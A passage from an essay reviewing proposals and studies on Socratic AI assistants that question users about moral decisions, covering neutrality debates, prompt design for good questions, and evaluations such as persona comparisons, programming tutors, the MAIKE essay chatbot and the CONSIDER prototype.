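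| Clarify concepts | Dictionaries, records of usage and experts in ethics | What do you mean by "betray"? |
| Test the logic | Rules for deduction, analogy and generalization, and a list of common fallacies | You said a promise always binds. Would this one bind if the clerk went to prison? |
| Test plausibility | The main ethical theories, and common sense | Most people would report a theft from a hospice. Why do you see it differently? |
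| Warn about the user's condition | Sensors that detect tiredness, hunger, noise or hormone levels | You slept three hours last night. Do you want to decide this now? |
| Help carry out the decision | Information about likely effects on others | If you give him a month, how will you know he has used it? |

They argue that this would protect and even increase the user's autonomy. The user speaks first and has the last word, and nobody has programmed the assistant to favour a moral theory. False beliefs and bad logic keep people from reaching conclusions they would endorse, so removing these obstacles makes them freer. Because the aim is for people to learn to reason, they should reason better even when they aren't using the machine.

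The sample questions that Lara and Deckers print don't entirely fit this description. Half of the fourteen begin "Do you know" or "Are you aware". One of these, "Are you aware that both assertions are contradictory?", is a statement phrased as a question. Laches and Ruth each had to agree, step by step, that their beliefs conflicted. A user who is simply told that she has contradicted herself may accept the machine's judgment, just as people accept its judgment about trolley problems.

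Lara and Deckers also hope that people will trust the assistant more than they would trust a human partner, and so find its arguments harder to resist. The experiments on moral advice make this look more like a danger than an advantage, because people who trust a machine's reasoning may stop checking it.

### Would a human teacher do it better?

In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) named the assistant SocrAI and asked why anyone would need it when a good teacher could use the same method. He compared the two on teaching skill, neutrality and ability to motivate.

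He expected software to find information faster than a human teacher and to be available at any hour in any language. He thought the human would be better at conversation, because virtual assistants were slow and missed nuances. That view of virtual assistants was reasonable in 2021 but is now badly out of date.

He thought a machine could be neutral because it would lack the group loyalties and other biases that evolution gave people, provided that its designers didn't add any. He wanted SocrAI to have no face or body and not to imitate the user's feelings, because a user who became attached to it would be easier to manipulate. Two years earlier, he and Deckers had suggested nearly the opposite, that people would trust an assistant more if its "personality" resembled theirs. Cheng's finding that people trust models that flatter them makes his later view look wiser.

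Lara argued that people are more motivated to act on conclusions they have worked out themselves, whoever asks the questions. He expected a machine to motivate people more than a human questioner could, because people think of machines as reliable. He thought the difference would be large if users could also pause at any point and demand the source of the machine's information.

The comparison is between an imaginary machine and an imaginary teacher, so we can't learn from it how real ones would perform. Lara also admits that being refuted is unpleasant, and that SocrAI would mainly suit people who already share Socrates' view that the unexamined life is not worth living. These people probably need SocrAI the least.

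### Can the rules be neutral?

Lara requires SocrAI to be neutral about *substantive* values, such as equality or loyalty, while enforcing *procedural* ones. Users must be consistent, define their terms, respect the facts and be able to imagine how other people think and feel. An obvious objection is that this would train sophists, people who can argue well for anything. Lara replies that many widely accepted moral views would fail these tests. Several incompatible views would pass, which he welcomes because he thinks people can choose their values freely only if more than one choice is acceptable.

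His reply means that the assistant can't be neutral in its effects. That alone is not a big problem, since more pupils from one school than from another can fail a fair exam. It is more serious that some of the rules themselves favor one side.

Lara and Deckers want the assistant to demand consistency. They say a person shouldn't justify one act because it makes everyone happier and another because it respects someone regardless of the consequences. The assistant should ask anyone who does this for a higher criterion that reconciles the two. A utilitarian can offer one. But W. D. Ross, a leading moral philosopher of the twentieth century, thought that we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and preventing harm, and no formula for ranking them. Ross hasn't contradicted himself, yet the assistant would keep asking him for a criterion he believes doesn't exist.

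Another problem is the alert that users receive when they depart from common sense. Lara and Deckers want it to make users think more carefully, not to favour common opinion, but it only prompts dissenters to do so. A Victorian campaigner for votes for women would have received the alert, but not her opponents.

Lara also assumes that moral values must be justifiable from an impersonal standpoint that gives everyone's interests equal consideration. Many philosophers agree, but someone who thinks friendship creates its own duties, as Ruth does, might want to debate that assumption before accepting it as a rule of the discussion. Lara would use virtual reality to show people how others experience a situation. Somebody has to choose whose experience to show, and Ruth might form different views after ten minutes as a hospice patient than after ten minutes as Martin.

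The computer scientist Francesca Rossi supports AI that questions people, but she concedes in *The Maieutic Machine* that its questions wouldn't be neutral, and that Socrates' weren't either, because choosing which assumption to challenge already influences where a conversation goes. One question she suggests is whether you would reach the same conclusion in the position of the person most exposed to the risks. It's an excellent question, but it directs attention to the most vulnerable person, whereas asking what each person had earned would not.

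Complete neutrality therefore seems impossible. The rule against asserting and denying the same thing comes close to being neutral, since anyone who argues relies on it, but an assistant limited to that rule would have little to say. A more realistic standard is even-handedness, which means pressing people equally hard whichever side they take. Developers could test this by having users argue for and against a practice such as euthanasia and comparing the challenges each side received. They could also let users dispute a rule, so that Ross could tell the assistant to stop asking for his formula.

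### Several voices with views of their own

Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, propose several AI interlocutors, each trained in a different moral tradition and speaking from its point of view, instead of a single neutral one. They object to the idea of a moral oracle because it assumes we already know many things we are still working out. Berber gives Stoicism, Confucianism and John Rawls's theory of justice as examples of traditions, and adds that the interlocutors might argue with each other as well as with the user.

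In Ruth's case, a Stoic interlocutor might ask which parts of the situation she controls. A Confucian one might ask how a good friend responds when a friend does wrong. A Rawlsian one might ask what rule about secrets she would choose if she didn't know whether she would be Ruth, Martin, the clerk or a patient. None of these questions is neutral, but Ruth would know which tradition each came from and could take that into account.

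An interlocutor with a position of its own could also make the moves on Berkowitz's list that a lone questioner can't. But Lind thinks opposing arguments should come from people who believe them. A Confucian interlocutor is software that produces Confucian arguments, and the company that built it might also have built the Stoic one.

Berber worries that so many viewpoints could overwhelm people and leave them indecisive, or convinced that no moral view is better than another. Participants in Lind's discussions seem to avoid this. They hear strong arguments from both sides and usually report better grounds for their judgment or a little less certainty. But they hear only two sides rather than eight, so Volkman and Gabriels' design would probably work better if it introduced the traditions one or two at a time. Somebody would still have to decide which traditions to include, so the problem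 of neutrality would remain, but outsiders can inspect a list of traditions much more easily than a habit of asking certain questions.

### Telling people and getting them to see

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, give a different reason for preferring questions. Suppose Rahij and Sonja are about to go for a walk, and Rahij notices that it has started to rain. He can tell Sonja, who will believe him if she trusts him. He then acts as an authority, and she defers to him. Or he can point at the window, and she will see the rain for herself. He then acts as a source of what Landes and colleagues call *inspiration*, and her knowledge no longer depends on him.

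They think machines that give moral advice should work in the second way, partly because understanding carries over to new cases. Someone who knows only that a friend says stealing is wrong will struggle with an unfamiliar kind of theft. They add that people owe it to their community to use their own moral judgment, because if everybody defers to an authority, nobody will notice when it is mistaken. They also compare taking moral advice on trust to "skipping leg day at the gym", because virtues need practice.

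Questions don't guarantee this kind of learning. Anyone who hears "Are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" from an authority will understand it as a recommendation to order the pizza. An assertion can also inspire, if the user treats it as something to think about. The effect depends on how people take what the machine says, which the designer can't fully control. In the experiments with the laptop and the uncle, people moved about as far toward the recommendation when it came without good reasons as when it came with them, so many users may treat even a Socratic assistant as an authority.

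Landes and colleagues define moral enhancement as better motivation, but most of their argument concerns understanding, and people can understand an argument without acting on it. Ethics professors understand the case against eating meat better than most people, yet they eat about as much meat as their colleagues. Giving people the chance to see reasons for themselves may well improve their reasoning, but the claim that it also makes them care more needs separate evidence.

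Berber's main doubt about the Socratic assistant is practical. Philosophers became interested in drugs and software because moral education was slow and didn't seem to work very well. A machine that questions people is another form of moral education. It is just as slow, requires as much patience, and may leave people without a decision. Someone who has to decide soon might also find it paternalistic to receive only questions.

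She is right that the proposal has ended up back where it started. But most adults get no moral education after they leave school, and few have a friend like Ana who will question them for an hour without taking over. A machine that did an ordinary teacher's job moderately well, at any hour and for almost nothing, would be worth having even if it was slow.

### Which questions, and in what order?

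Galatolo and colleagues like the Socratic proposal but complain that Lara and Deckers never say which patterns of reasoning the assistant should follow. They offer a formal account of their own. The assistant receives a description of a moral problem, q, and then:

1. lists the relevant actions, A(q);
2. predicts the probable consequences of each action;
3. takes abstract values, such as loyalty, and works out what each requires in this situation, so that a value v becomes a precept p = ψ(q, v);
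4. checks each action and its consequences against these precepts.

For Ruth, the actions might be to stay silent, report Martin, or give him a month to confess. Loyalty might become "don't expose him before he has had a chance to own up", and justice "don't let anyone else suffer for what he did". Giving him a month satisfies both precepts as long as nobody else comes under suspicion and he takes no more money. The third step keeps the system from applying a fixed rule such as "never lie" to every case, because loyalty can require different things of different people.

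According to Galatolo and colleagues, an assistant needs both deduction, which works out what follows from given premises, and abduction, which looks for the most plausible hypothesis when the premises don't settle the matter. They tested several open language models and found persistent weaknesses in abduction.

Their complaint is partly unfair. Lara and Deckers name several patterns, including deduction, analogy and generalization, and suggest checking for common fallacies. But a user may make a dozen claims in five minutes, and Lara and Deckers don't explain how the assistant should decide which one to question, how hard to press, or when to stop.

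The formal account doesn't settle this either, because it describes an assistant that does the reasoning and shows the user the result. A designer could make the assistant Socratic by having it ask the user to work through each step, with questions such as "What could you do?", "What would follow?" and "What does loyalty require of you here?" But the four steps don't check whether the user's own beliefs are consistent, which was the purpose of questioning Laches.

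Teachers have already worked out some of the missing instructions. Paul and Elder base each question on the last answer, and Lind alternates support and challenge about every ten minutes. Such patterns matter because conversation alone doesn't make people reflect. *Are You Sure This is What You Really Want?*, a paper on recommendation chatbots, points out that people can answer every question according to whatever they most want at that moment. It proposes making the chatbot more inquisitive and giving its questions a deliberate pattern.

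### Can a machine be Socratic?

Some critics would say that better instructions can't make a language model do what Socrates did. In their view, it can only imitate him, because it has no convictions, nothing at stake and no ignorance of its own to confess.

Plato's theory of knowledge sets an even stricter standard. In the *Meno* and the *Phaedo*, learning means recollecting things that the soul knew before birth. In the *Phaedo* these include the *Forms*, perfect and unchanging objects such as equality itself, which equal sticks and stones copy poorly. A language model has no such memories, only patterns in what fallible people have written. In the *Theaetetus*, Socrates says that jurors whom a clever speaker has persuaded don't *know* what happened, even if their verdict is right. A Platonist could say the same of a model that has absorbed millions of moral arguments without examining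 any. Socrates could guide the slave boy to the diagonal because he knew geometry and could anticipate the boy's mistakes. If a teacher must first be a good student, a model that never understood justice can only lead people toward whatever was in its training.

Few people now believe in recollection, and Lara and Deckers explicitly leave it out of their version of the method. Even without it, a questioner who doesn't have the answer can't reliably guide others to it, which is a good reason to keep machines and most people away from guided questioning on moral matters. Open questioning demands less, since Socrates the midwife claims no wisdom of his own, but a machine would still need some of his skill at telling a genuine idea from a false one.

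Lara and Deckers deny that computers can make moral judgments at all, which gives their critics some support. They imagine a man who is about to boil some unfamiliar animals that look like mussels. If the animals spoke to him, he might be touched and change his mind, but Lara and Deckers expect that a computer would go on treating them as mussels because it lacks emotional sensitivity. A current language model would be unlikely to ignore the fact that the animals spoke. But if Lara and Deckers are right about subtler cases, their own assistant would often fail to ask about the detail that mattered most.

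In *Can Artificial Intelligence be Socratic?*, Dirzyte and Patapas (2026) defend the idea by describing the qualities a Socratic questioner needs, which they call "Socratic Intelligence": curiosity, critical self-awareness, the analysis of assumptions, skill in dialogue and intellectual humility. They think a language model with these qualities could support human learning and use Socratic questioning to check its own processing.

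This standard is more useful than Plato's because researchers can look for some of these qualities in a transcript. For example, they can check whether the questioner found the assumption behind a claim. Humility is harder to detect because a model can write "I may be wrong" before every sentence without ever changing its approach. A fairer test would be whether it drops a line of questioning when the user gives a good answer.

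The two sides disagree partly because the Platonist asks what the questioner is, while Dirzyte and Patapas mostly ask what it can do. For moral education, what it can do matters more, unless what it is affects how people respond. *Limitations of Computational Morality* warns that nobody has properly examined the assumption that moral expertise exists and that machines could have it. An advisor that gives verdicts depends heavily on that assumption, much more than a Socratic assistant does, because a Socratic assistant leaves the verdict to the user.

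### Does the questioner have to mean it?

In Plato's dialogues, the person who answers has a duty to be sincere. Socrates insists that Laches and Protagoras say what they believe, but his own sincerity is open to doubt, and in the *Republic* Thrasymachus accuses him of only pretending not to know. If his questions still worked on people who suspected him of pretending, the method can work even when the questioner lacks conviction.

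Landes, Voinea and Uszkai give a good example of how little sincerity may matter. Sonja, now a biologist, has a running joke with Rahij that whenever they meet, one of them says the other's new paper gets the statistics badly wrong. One day he makes the joke, she thinks back over her draft, and she realizes there is a mistake, which Rahij knew nothing about. In the same way, the question about the innocent clerk would have shown Ruth that her rule fails even if she had read it on a card from a board game.

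In another version of the story, though, Rahij jokingly asks Sonja whether she ran the right tests, and she laughs and forgets about it. Then Billy, who knows a lot about statistics, asks her in the same words, and she has good reason to go back and check. A question has to seem worth the effort of answering. Sincerity can make it seem so, but a good track record may too, since chess players study a computer's moves without supposing that it cares who wins. In the trolley experiment, telling people that advice came from ChatGPT made no detectable difference to whether they followed it. But following advice takes no effort and answering a hard question does, so people may be less patient with questions from a machine.

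Some questions also lose part of their meaning when no person is asking them. If Ana asks Ruth, "Would you still trust me if I had kept quiet about something like this?", Ruth has to think about a real friendship. A model has no friendship with Ruth, so it would do better to ask her about Ana.

Pretence is more of a problem than missing conviction. Users have no good way to check a model's claim that "I'm as puzzled as you are", and they may feel tricked if they later decide it was an act. The model can easily avoid this by asking the question without claiming to be puzzled. A hidden aim is worse, because people can't correct for a bias they don't know about, whether the questioner is a human or a machine. Ana could have told Ruth at the start that she thought Martin should confess, and then asked the same questions.

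## Can a language model be prompted to question well?

Lara and Deckers never explained how their Socratic assistant should choose its next question. Developers have to specify how, because a language model told only to ask questions will ask some poor ones. Most of the systems below try to prevent poor questions with prompts rather than further training.

### What a good question has to do

A good question fits what the person has just said, probes one thing, can be answered on the spot, doesn't repeat anything and doesn't give away a verdict. Suppose Ruth has just said that she must keep quiet about the hospice theft because Martin trusted her. Each of the invented questions below fails in one way.

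| A good question | A question to Ruth that fails |
|---|---|
| Fits what she just said | What role do promises play in a healthy society? |
| Probes one thing | Would it matter if he'd taken less, or if he were a stranger, or if you hadn't promised? |
| Is answerable on the spot | How many people who steal from charities ever pay the money back? |
| Doesn't repeat anything | Why do you feel you have to keep quiet? |
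| Leaves the verdict to her | Wouldn't you feel better if you told someone? |

Models have made most of these mistakes. *Can Language Models Employ the Socratic Method?* (2023) had two OpenAI models help students find bugs in their code, and classified the unhelpful remarks as irrelevant, repeated, too direct or premature. A remark is too direct if it reveals the bug, and premature if it leads students to change the code before they know what is wrong with it. Asking Ruth how she plans to break the news to Martin would be premature in the same way. GPT-3.5 made 53 irrelevant remarks and the newer GPT-4 made 8, so better models avoid some of these errors without help from the prompt. *Improving Socratic Question Generation using Data Augmentation and Preference Optimization* (2024) used bad questions of the same four kinds as training material.

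*Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025) lists other failures that earlier researchers had found in models' questions about a text. Some questions were too generic, some brought in ideas that weren't in the text, some rested on bad reasoning, and some only checked whether the reader had understood. Generic questions are probably the hardest to get rid of, because a question like "What evidence do you have for that?" suits almost any argument, though it rarely helps much.

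The most practical rules for moral questions come from *ClarifyDelphi* (2022), a project on asking for missing facts before judging a situation. Its instructions to the people who wrote sample questions ruled out judgmental questions, leading questions and disguised advice. They gave "Is that a moral thing to do?" as an example of a bad question and "Is the person you are sleeping with in an open relationship?" as a good one. If someone was thinking of getting a pet, it was bad to ask "Did you consider a plant instead?" and good to ask how much time they had to look after a pet.

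None of this rules out hard questions. Ana's question about the innocent clerk strongly challenged Ruth's rule about promises but still left her four beliefs to choose between, whereas "Wouldn't you feel better if you told someone?" presents telling someone as her only option.

### A prompt and two replies

This invented system prompt turns the requirements into instructions:

> You help people think about a moral decision by asking about their own reasons. Ask one short question at a time and wait for the answer. Base it on something the person has just said, and use their words. Choose a claim that the rest of their view depends on, then ask what it means or test it with a concrete case. Don't ask for facts they would have to look up, or for anything they have already told you. If two of their claims conflict, point to both and ask which they are less sure of. Don't praise or criticize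 their view, and don't hint at what they should do. If they ask what you would do, say that the decision is theirs and go back to their reasons. If anyone may be in danger, stop asking questions and help them get help.

Ruth writes that she has to keep quiet because Martin trusted her and would never have told her otherwise. A good reply would be, "You say you're bound because he trusted you. If he had told you the same thing without asking you to promise, would you be free to tell someone?" This is a single question in her own words that she can answer without looking anything up. Either answer would help show what is keeping her quiet. If she says yes, the promise matters more than the trust. If she says no, she would have been bound without any promise, so her rule about promises isn't the reason.

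A bad reply would be: "It's clear how much you care about Martin, and loyalty like yours is rare. But have you thought about the patients whose money he took? What does the law say about people who know of a theft and stay silent, and wouldn't Martin be relieved if it all came out?" It opens with flattery, then asks three questions. One needs a lawyer to answer, and the other two amount to advice to report him. The reply also ignores what Ruth said about trust. A quick reader might call it Socratic because most of it is questions.

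The ban on praise may not be enough to keep a model neutral, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often take even a neutral reply as approval. It is also impossible to tell from reading a prompt whether a model will keep following it throughout a long conversation.

### Four personas and six dilemmas

Wu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, compared a Socratic prompt with three others. They used five models (Kimi-2.5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and Gemini-3) and gave each of them four personas through system prompts:

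- The Socratic persona asks probing questions to expose inconsistencies and refuses to give direct answers.
- The guardian angel listens, comforts and accepts the user's feelings.
- The rational counsellor weighs costs, benefits and principles, and offers no emotional support.
- The virtue exemplar combines questions, sympathy and analysis, and shifts between them to suit the situation.

Each persona faced six dilemmas. A pregnant woman learns that her fetus has Down syndrome, and her husband wants her to end the pregnancy. An employee discovers fraud and is afraid to report it. A friend confesses to a serious, non-violent offence and begs for secrecy, which is almost exactly Ruth's problem. A successful middle-aged person feels that life has no meaning. A doctor has one organ to give to either a young, unemployed patient with a history of alcohol abuse or an elderly philanthropist. In the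 last dilemma, the user relies on AI for nearly every decision and can't stop.

Every conversation had three messages from the "user". The first described the dilemma. The second resisted help, for instance with "I just feel too terrible to decide". The third asked what the model would choose in the user's place, and why. Five models, four personas, six dilemmas and three turns make 360 replies.

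Wu and colleagues scored the replies from 1 to 7 on six qualities: support for the user's autonomy, help with thinking ("cognitive scaffolding"), recognition of emotions, value neutrality, constructive challenge and relationship building. They then rewarded personas for being equally good at all six. If m is a persona's mean score and s is the standard deviation of its six scores, then:

balance = 1 − s ÷ m

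final score = m × balance

| Persona | Mean | Balance | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socratic | 5.950 | 0.773 | 4.599 |
| Guardian angel | 5.917 | 0.822 | 4.864 |
| Rational counsellor | 4.022 | 0.777 | 3.125 |
| Virtue exemplar | 5.639 | 0.951 | 5.363 |

The Socratic persona had the highest mean, but it was weak on emotions, and its final score was 5.950 × 0.773 = 4.599. The virtue exemplar had a lower mean but much more even scores, so it won with 5.639 × 0.951 = 5.363.

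The winner therefore depends on the balance score. Multiplying out m × (1 − s ÷ m) gives m − s, so the final score is the mean minus the spread, which penalizes uneven scores heavily. An assistant that scored 4.6 on everything would beat the Socratic persona, even with a mean 1.35 points lower. Someone who already has a sympathetic friend might reasonably prefer the Socratic persona despite its uneven scores.

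The plain mean isn't a fair comparison either. A reply gets top marks for cognitive scaffolding if it uses "Socratic questioning", so the Socratic persona gained points by definition. Scores for recognition of emotions and relationship building correlated at 0.95, so the mean effectively counted warmth twice, which helped the guardian angel. The virtue exemplar's prompt asked for questions, sympathy and analysis together, so its balance may show only that the models followed the prompt.

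The scoring also depended heavily on the principal researcher, who scored about 80 percent of the conversations alone. The principal researcher and a student who didn't know the hypotheses both scored the rest. Their agreement averaged 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and was lowest for the Socratic persona, at 0.64. Wu and colleagues had removed the names of the models and personas from the transcripts, but the scorers could easily have guessed which persona wrote a reply full of questions.

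The most serious limitation is that no real users took part. The researchers sent a standard second message, whatever the model had asked in its first reply. If the Socratic persona asked the frightened employee what she owed her colleagues, it never got an answer. The study therefore measured opening questions and reactions to resistance, but not the skill Paul and Elder put first, building each question on the last answer. The third message asked for a verdict, but the rubric gave top marks for neutrality to a model that returned the question to the user.

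Wu and colleagues also conclude that the Socratic persona was better at eliciting reflection in existential dilemmas, but their study included no users, and they report only scores averaged over all six dilemmas. Their results do show that the same models behave quite differently under different prompts, and that a prompt can keep a model asking questions for at least a few turns. Wu and colleagues also recommend suspending Socratic questioning at the first signs that a user may be at risk, which is sensible whatever the scores.

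### Keeping the answer back

*Can AI be a Teaching Partner?* (De Souza, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested the follow-up questions that were missing from the persona study, this time in programming lessons. Six judges with advanced programming knowledge pretended to be beginners learning C. Between April and July 2025, they worked through 25 exercises with the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. In each conversation they pasted in a prompt and an exercise, then exchanged five to ten messages with the model. They could say they didn't know, give a wrong answer on purpose or ask for another explanation. They gave a right answer only if the model had already supplied the information.

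The Socratic prompt instructed the models to ask one question at a time and to give a counterexample whenever the student went wrong. Of the two other prompts, one instructed them to teach through examples and the other through explanations and analogies. All three included a warning against giving immediate solutions. Each figure below comes from 150 conversations.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | DeepSeek |
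|---|---|---|---|
| *Gave the solution away* | | | |
| Socratic prompt | 0% | 1.3% | 30% |
| Socratic prompt, partly | 1.3% | 2% | 26.7% |
| Explanations prompt | 2.7% | 0% | 62% |
| Examples prompt | 21.3% | 2% | 70.7% |
| *Socratic prompt, judges' scores out of 5* | | | |
| Used counterexamples | 4.41 | 4.16 | 3.31 |
| Taught only by questions | 4.80 | 4.65 | 4.20 |
| Promoted critical thinking | 4.67 | 4.41 | 3.96 |

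DeepSeek gave away all or part of the solution in more than half of its Socratic conversations, while ChatGPT and Gemini hardly ever did. But DeepSeek did so much more often with the other prompts, and ChatGPT did so in 21.3 percent of conversations with the examples prompt and none with the Socratic one. A model that has to produce an example can easily include the answer by accident. Since every prompt discouraged immediate solutions, telling a model what to do instead seems to help.

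The judges also noticed problems that the percentages don't measure. DeepSeek sometimes wrote out a long sample conversation, including both the teacher's and the student's lines. Gemini tended to begin with the basics. In an exercise about arrays (lists of values), it kept asking about variables and often hadn't reached the exercise by the time the messages ran out. Each of its questions may have been fine, but a beginner would have learned little about arrays.

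These models are now old, so the percentages don't describe current products. The judges also knew which model they were talking to. Still, the results show that a prompt can work well on one model and badly on another, so a developer who changes the model has to test the prompt again.

The results also apply only partly to moral questions. A judge can easily see that a model has printed a complete program, but a moral verdict can be hidden in a question. A judge counting the answers a model gives away would count "Wouldn't you feel better if you told someone?" as a question. The judges also knew when a beginner's answer was wrong and needed a counterexample. Nobody has an answer key for Ruth, so a model can only test what she says against other things she believes.

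### Too many jobs for one prompt

It is hard for a tutor to withhold an answer when a frustrated student can see that the tutor knows it and asks for it directly. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) calls this "refusal-under-knowledge" and finds that prompt instructions are "necessary but not sufficient" to handle it. A single prompt has to keep the tutor friendly, Socratic, accurate and silent about the solution, and these aims conflict when the student pushes. Developers therefore need to test the tutor on people who are trying hard to get the answer. In a moral conversation, such a person might say, "Please, just tell me what you'd do."

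*Ethics Training Agents* (2026) found a similar overload in a system where AI agents join people in a group discussion about ethics. When the agents wrote a question in a single step, they often asked about specialist knowledge or something that didn't belong to that stage of the exercise, and sometimes they addressed the question to themselves. Pilot testers also disliked agents suddenly posting a lot of text and found long messages tiring to read, which is another reason to keep to one short question.

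Developers can instead divide the work between several prompts. *Critical Inker* (Hugenroth, Danry and Maes, 2026) describes a tool that does this for people writing argumentative essays. One prompt picks out the main claim and the reasons for it. Another decides whether each reason, if true, would support its claim. A third lists the faulty links between reasons and claims, worst first, and a fourth talks to the writer about one of them at a time. The developers first tried extracting the argument and checking its logic in a single step, but the model did worse.

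As a result, the chatbot can ask specific questions, quoting the writer's claim and reason and asking how one supports the other. It adds a reminder to the essay only after the writer has stated the problem. On test material, the tool found 91.2 percent of the links that human annotators had marked and judged validity correctly 87 percent of the time.

Four of the seven people in a pilot used the chatbot. One complained that it "asked a question which was answered in the subsequent sentences", but also said that arguing with it had encouraged them to flesh out the point. We can't tell from one complaint among four users how common the problem is, but it isn't surprising, because the tool breaks an essay into pairs of claims and reasons, and people often deal with an objection a few lines later.

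The 87 percent matters more for moral use. If the error rate were similar on real essays, the model would misjudge about one link in an essay with ten. The chatbot's prompt describes the Socratic method as "subtly directing the users intention towards a flaw in their reasoning", so the chatbot might lead a writer toward a flaw that isn't there. In a moral argument, the model may mistake a disagreement over a premise for a broken link.

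### Eight questions and a judge

MAIKE is a chatbot that helps secondary-school pupils improve their essays without writing any of the text. Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Writing*, built it from many separate prompts to the same small open model, Ministral 3 8B. It has five modules:

1. *Diagnosis.* The model labels the parts of the essay as the main position, claims, premises or rebuttals, and marks each as strong or weak. It notes anything missing and picks the two weakest parts. Three further prompts rate the whole essay for logic, persuasiveness and fairness to other views. The pupil never sees any of this.
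2. *Question pool.* Four generators write eight questions between them. One generator works on the weak parts and has to quote the passage. Each of the others works on one of the three ratings and asks about the essay as a whole.
3. *Judge.* Another prompt chooses one question. It looks, in this order, for relevance to a weakness, answerability without research, a suitable scope, no repetition, Socratic form and clarity.
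4. *Dialogue.* In "Think" mode, MAIKE helps the pupil examine the issue through follow-up questions. In "Write" mode, it helps the pupil plan a change to the essay. It moves on after five turns in either mode, or earlier if the pupil chooses.
5. *Revision review.* When the pupil submits a new version, the model compares it with the old one, and the cycle starts again.

To write each reply, the dialogue module first updates a *student model*, a set of notes on what the pupil seems to understand or misunderstand, which issues are still open, and whether the pupil needs support, an explanation or a nudge back to the task. It uses these notes to write a one-line strategy, then drafts three replies and chooses one. Each draft must respond to the pupil's last message and contain one question. In Think mode, the question must also belong to one of Paul's six types.

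Favero and colleagues give a made-up example in which a pupil writes that getting the right answer means we have learned. MAIKE asks how a right answer shows that. The pupil concedes that it may only show copying, and MAIKE asks what would show more than copying. The pupil suggests being able to explain why the answer works and to solve a similar problem without AI, then rewrites the passage to include both tests.

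This design addresses nearly every failure in the table about Ruth. The notes guard against repetition, the quotations against generic questions, and the judge against questions that nobody could answer without looking things up. But the design doesn't guard against a wrong diagnosis. If the model marks a strong claim as weak, every later step builds on the mistake, and the pupil has no way of knowing.

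The method of writing several questions and judging them comes from *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025), which won a competition to write useful critical questions about passages from debates. The win is a good sign, but questions are harder to grade than answers because, as *There Is No Such Thing as a Dumb Question* (2025) points out, a question isn't true or false. The competition gave each new question the label of the most similar question that people had already labelled, and human evaluators judged any question without a close enough match. A computer that compares questions this way would probably treat "Does she deserve to know?" and "Doesn't she deserve to know?" as almost the same, though only the first leaves the answer open.

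### Two hours in a Swiss classroom

Favero and colleagues tested MAIKE in June and July 2026 with 65 pupils at four Swiss schools. The pupils wrote an essay on whether using AI changes what it means to learn, then revised it with the help of a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned 31 pupils to MAIKE and 34 to a control chatbot with the same language model, screen and two modes. The control ran on a single tutoring prompt, which also told it not to supply answers or text. The study therefore directly tests whether MAIKE's extra components work better than one reasonable prompt.

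Three pupils hardly did the task, which left 30 with MAIKE and 32 with the control.

| | MAIKE | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils' messages about ideas | 56% | 44% |
| Pupils' messages about wording or procedure | 32% | 44% |
| Overall essay score rose | 12 of 30 | 13 of 32 |
| Overall essay score fell | 0 of 30 | 3 of 32 |
| Score for logic rose | 5 of 30 | 11 of 32 |
| Median wait for a reply | 18.3 seconds | 4.1 seconds |

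MAIKE's pupils talked more about their arguments, but their essays were no more likely to improve (40 percent against 41). The difference in talk is uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes. It may also have arisen because the chatbot asked about the pupils' arguments, since someone asked about an assumption will usually reply about it.

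The essay scores were coarse, so a real improvement could have gone unnoticed. Two teachers graded each quality as weak, fair or good, and the researchers dropped two of the five qualities because the teachers agreed on them no better than chance. Still, the scores don't support the idea that better-chosen questions lead to better essays within an hour or so.

In the MAIKE group, pupils who more often made a real change to their essay after discussing ideas tended to gain more (a correlation of 0.49, against −0.14 in the control group). Some of this could be luck, because Favero and colleagues looked at 13 such measures in a small sample. But it fits the general problem that a good conversation helps little if the person doesn't act on it.

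The essay question wasn't a moral one, and MAIKE would need changes to handle a case like Ruth's. It starts from a complete essay, whereas Ruth began with one sentence and worked out the rest of her view by answering questions. A developer could ask users to write a paragraph about their problem first. Diagnosis would also need more care, since marking "a promise to a friend must always be kept" as a weak claim takes a position on it.

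### Arguing the other side

*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CONSIDER, a prototype for moral questions that does more than ask questions. The researchers designed it for subjects such as abortion, immigration and war, where people's views are part of who they are and no middle position would satisfy both sides. They follow the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who thought that people should take opposing views seriously because those views may be right, partly right, or at least help people understand their own. They don't aim to make users more moderate.

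The conversation has five stages, with separate agents running on Meta's Llama-3 model:

1. The user picks a topic and narrows it to something concrete, such as whether a particular action in a war was justified.
2. An agent asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly. It writes a summary, which the user confirms or corrects.
3. Another agent uses the summary to write a profile of an opponent, with core values, commitments that aren't negotiable, specific claims and a main reason for rejecting the user's view.
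4. A third agent argues from this profile. It also asks questions and tries to find out whether the disagreement is about facts or values.
5. Other agents analyse the conversation. They show the user where the two sides agreed and differed, which moral concerns came up, and how much "epistemic humility" the user displayed.

Suppose someone thinks their country should admit more refugees because it can easily afford to. An opponent might ask whether they would still think so if doing so lowered wages for the poorest workers. If they would, arguing about wage statistics won't settle the disagreement, which is about what citizens owe to outsiders.

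The third stage is the cleverest because it fixes the opponent's position in advance. A model that makes up its objections as it goes along tends to borrow the user's wording and soften its objections when the user pushes back. A fixed position gives the agent a consistent basis for its arguments. Like Volkman and Gabriels' interlocutors, the agent can also raise considerations of its own, and the user knows which side it is arguing.

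Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER at a seminar in February 2026 and identified several risks in discussion. Users may treat the conversation as a debate to win, especially if the agent never concedes a point. People who feel attacked may become more certain of their views. Some users may come to prefer arguing with software to arguing with people. In the second stage, users who repeatedly approve the model's summary of their beliefs may gradually adopt its wording, and the confirmation step only partly protects against this.

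The seminar was a way of finding problems, and it didn't measure whether anyone understood their own view or the opposing one any better, which Hohnen-Ford and colleagues say still needs testing. They also point out that CONSIDER can't look anything up. If a user cites a false statistic, the agent can ask what would follow if it were true but can't check whether it is.

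## Can a language model be trained to question?

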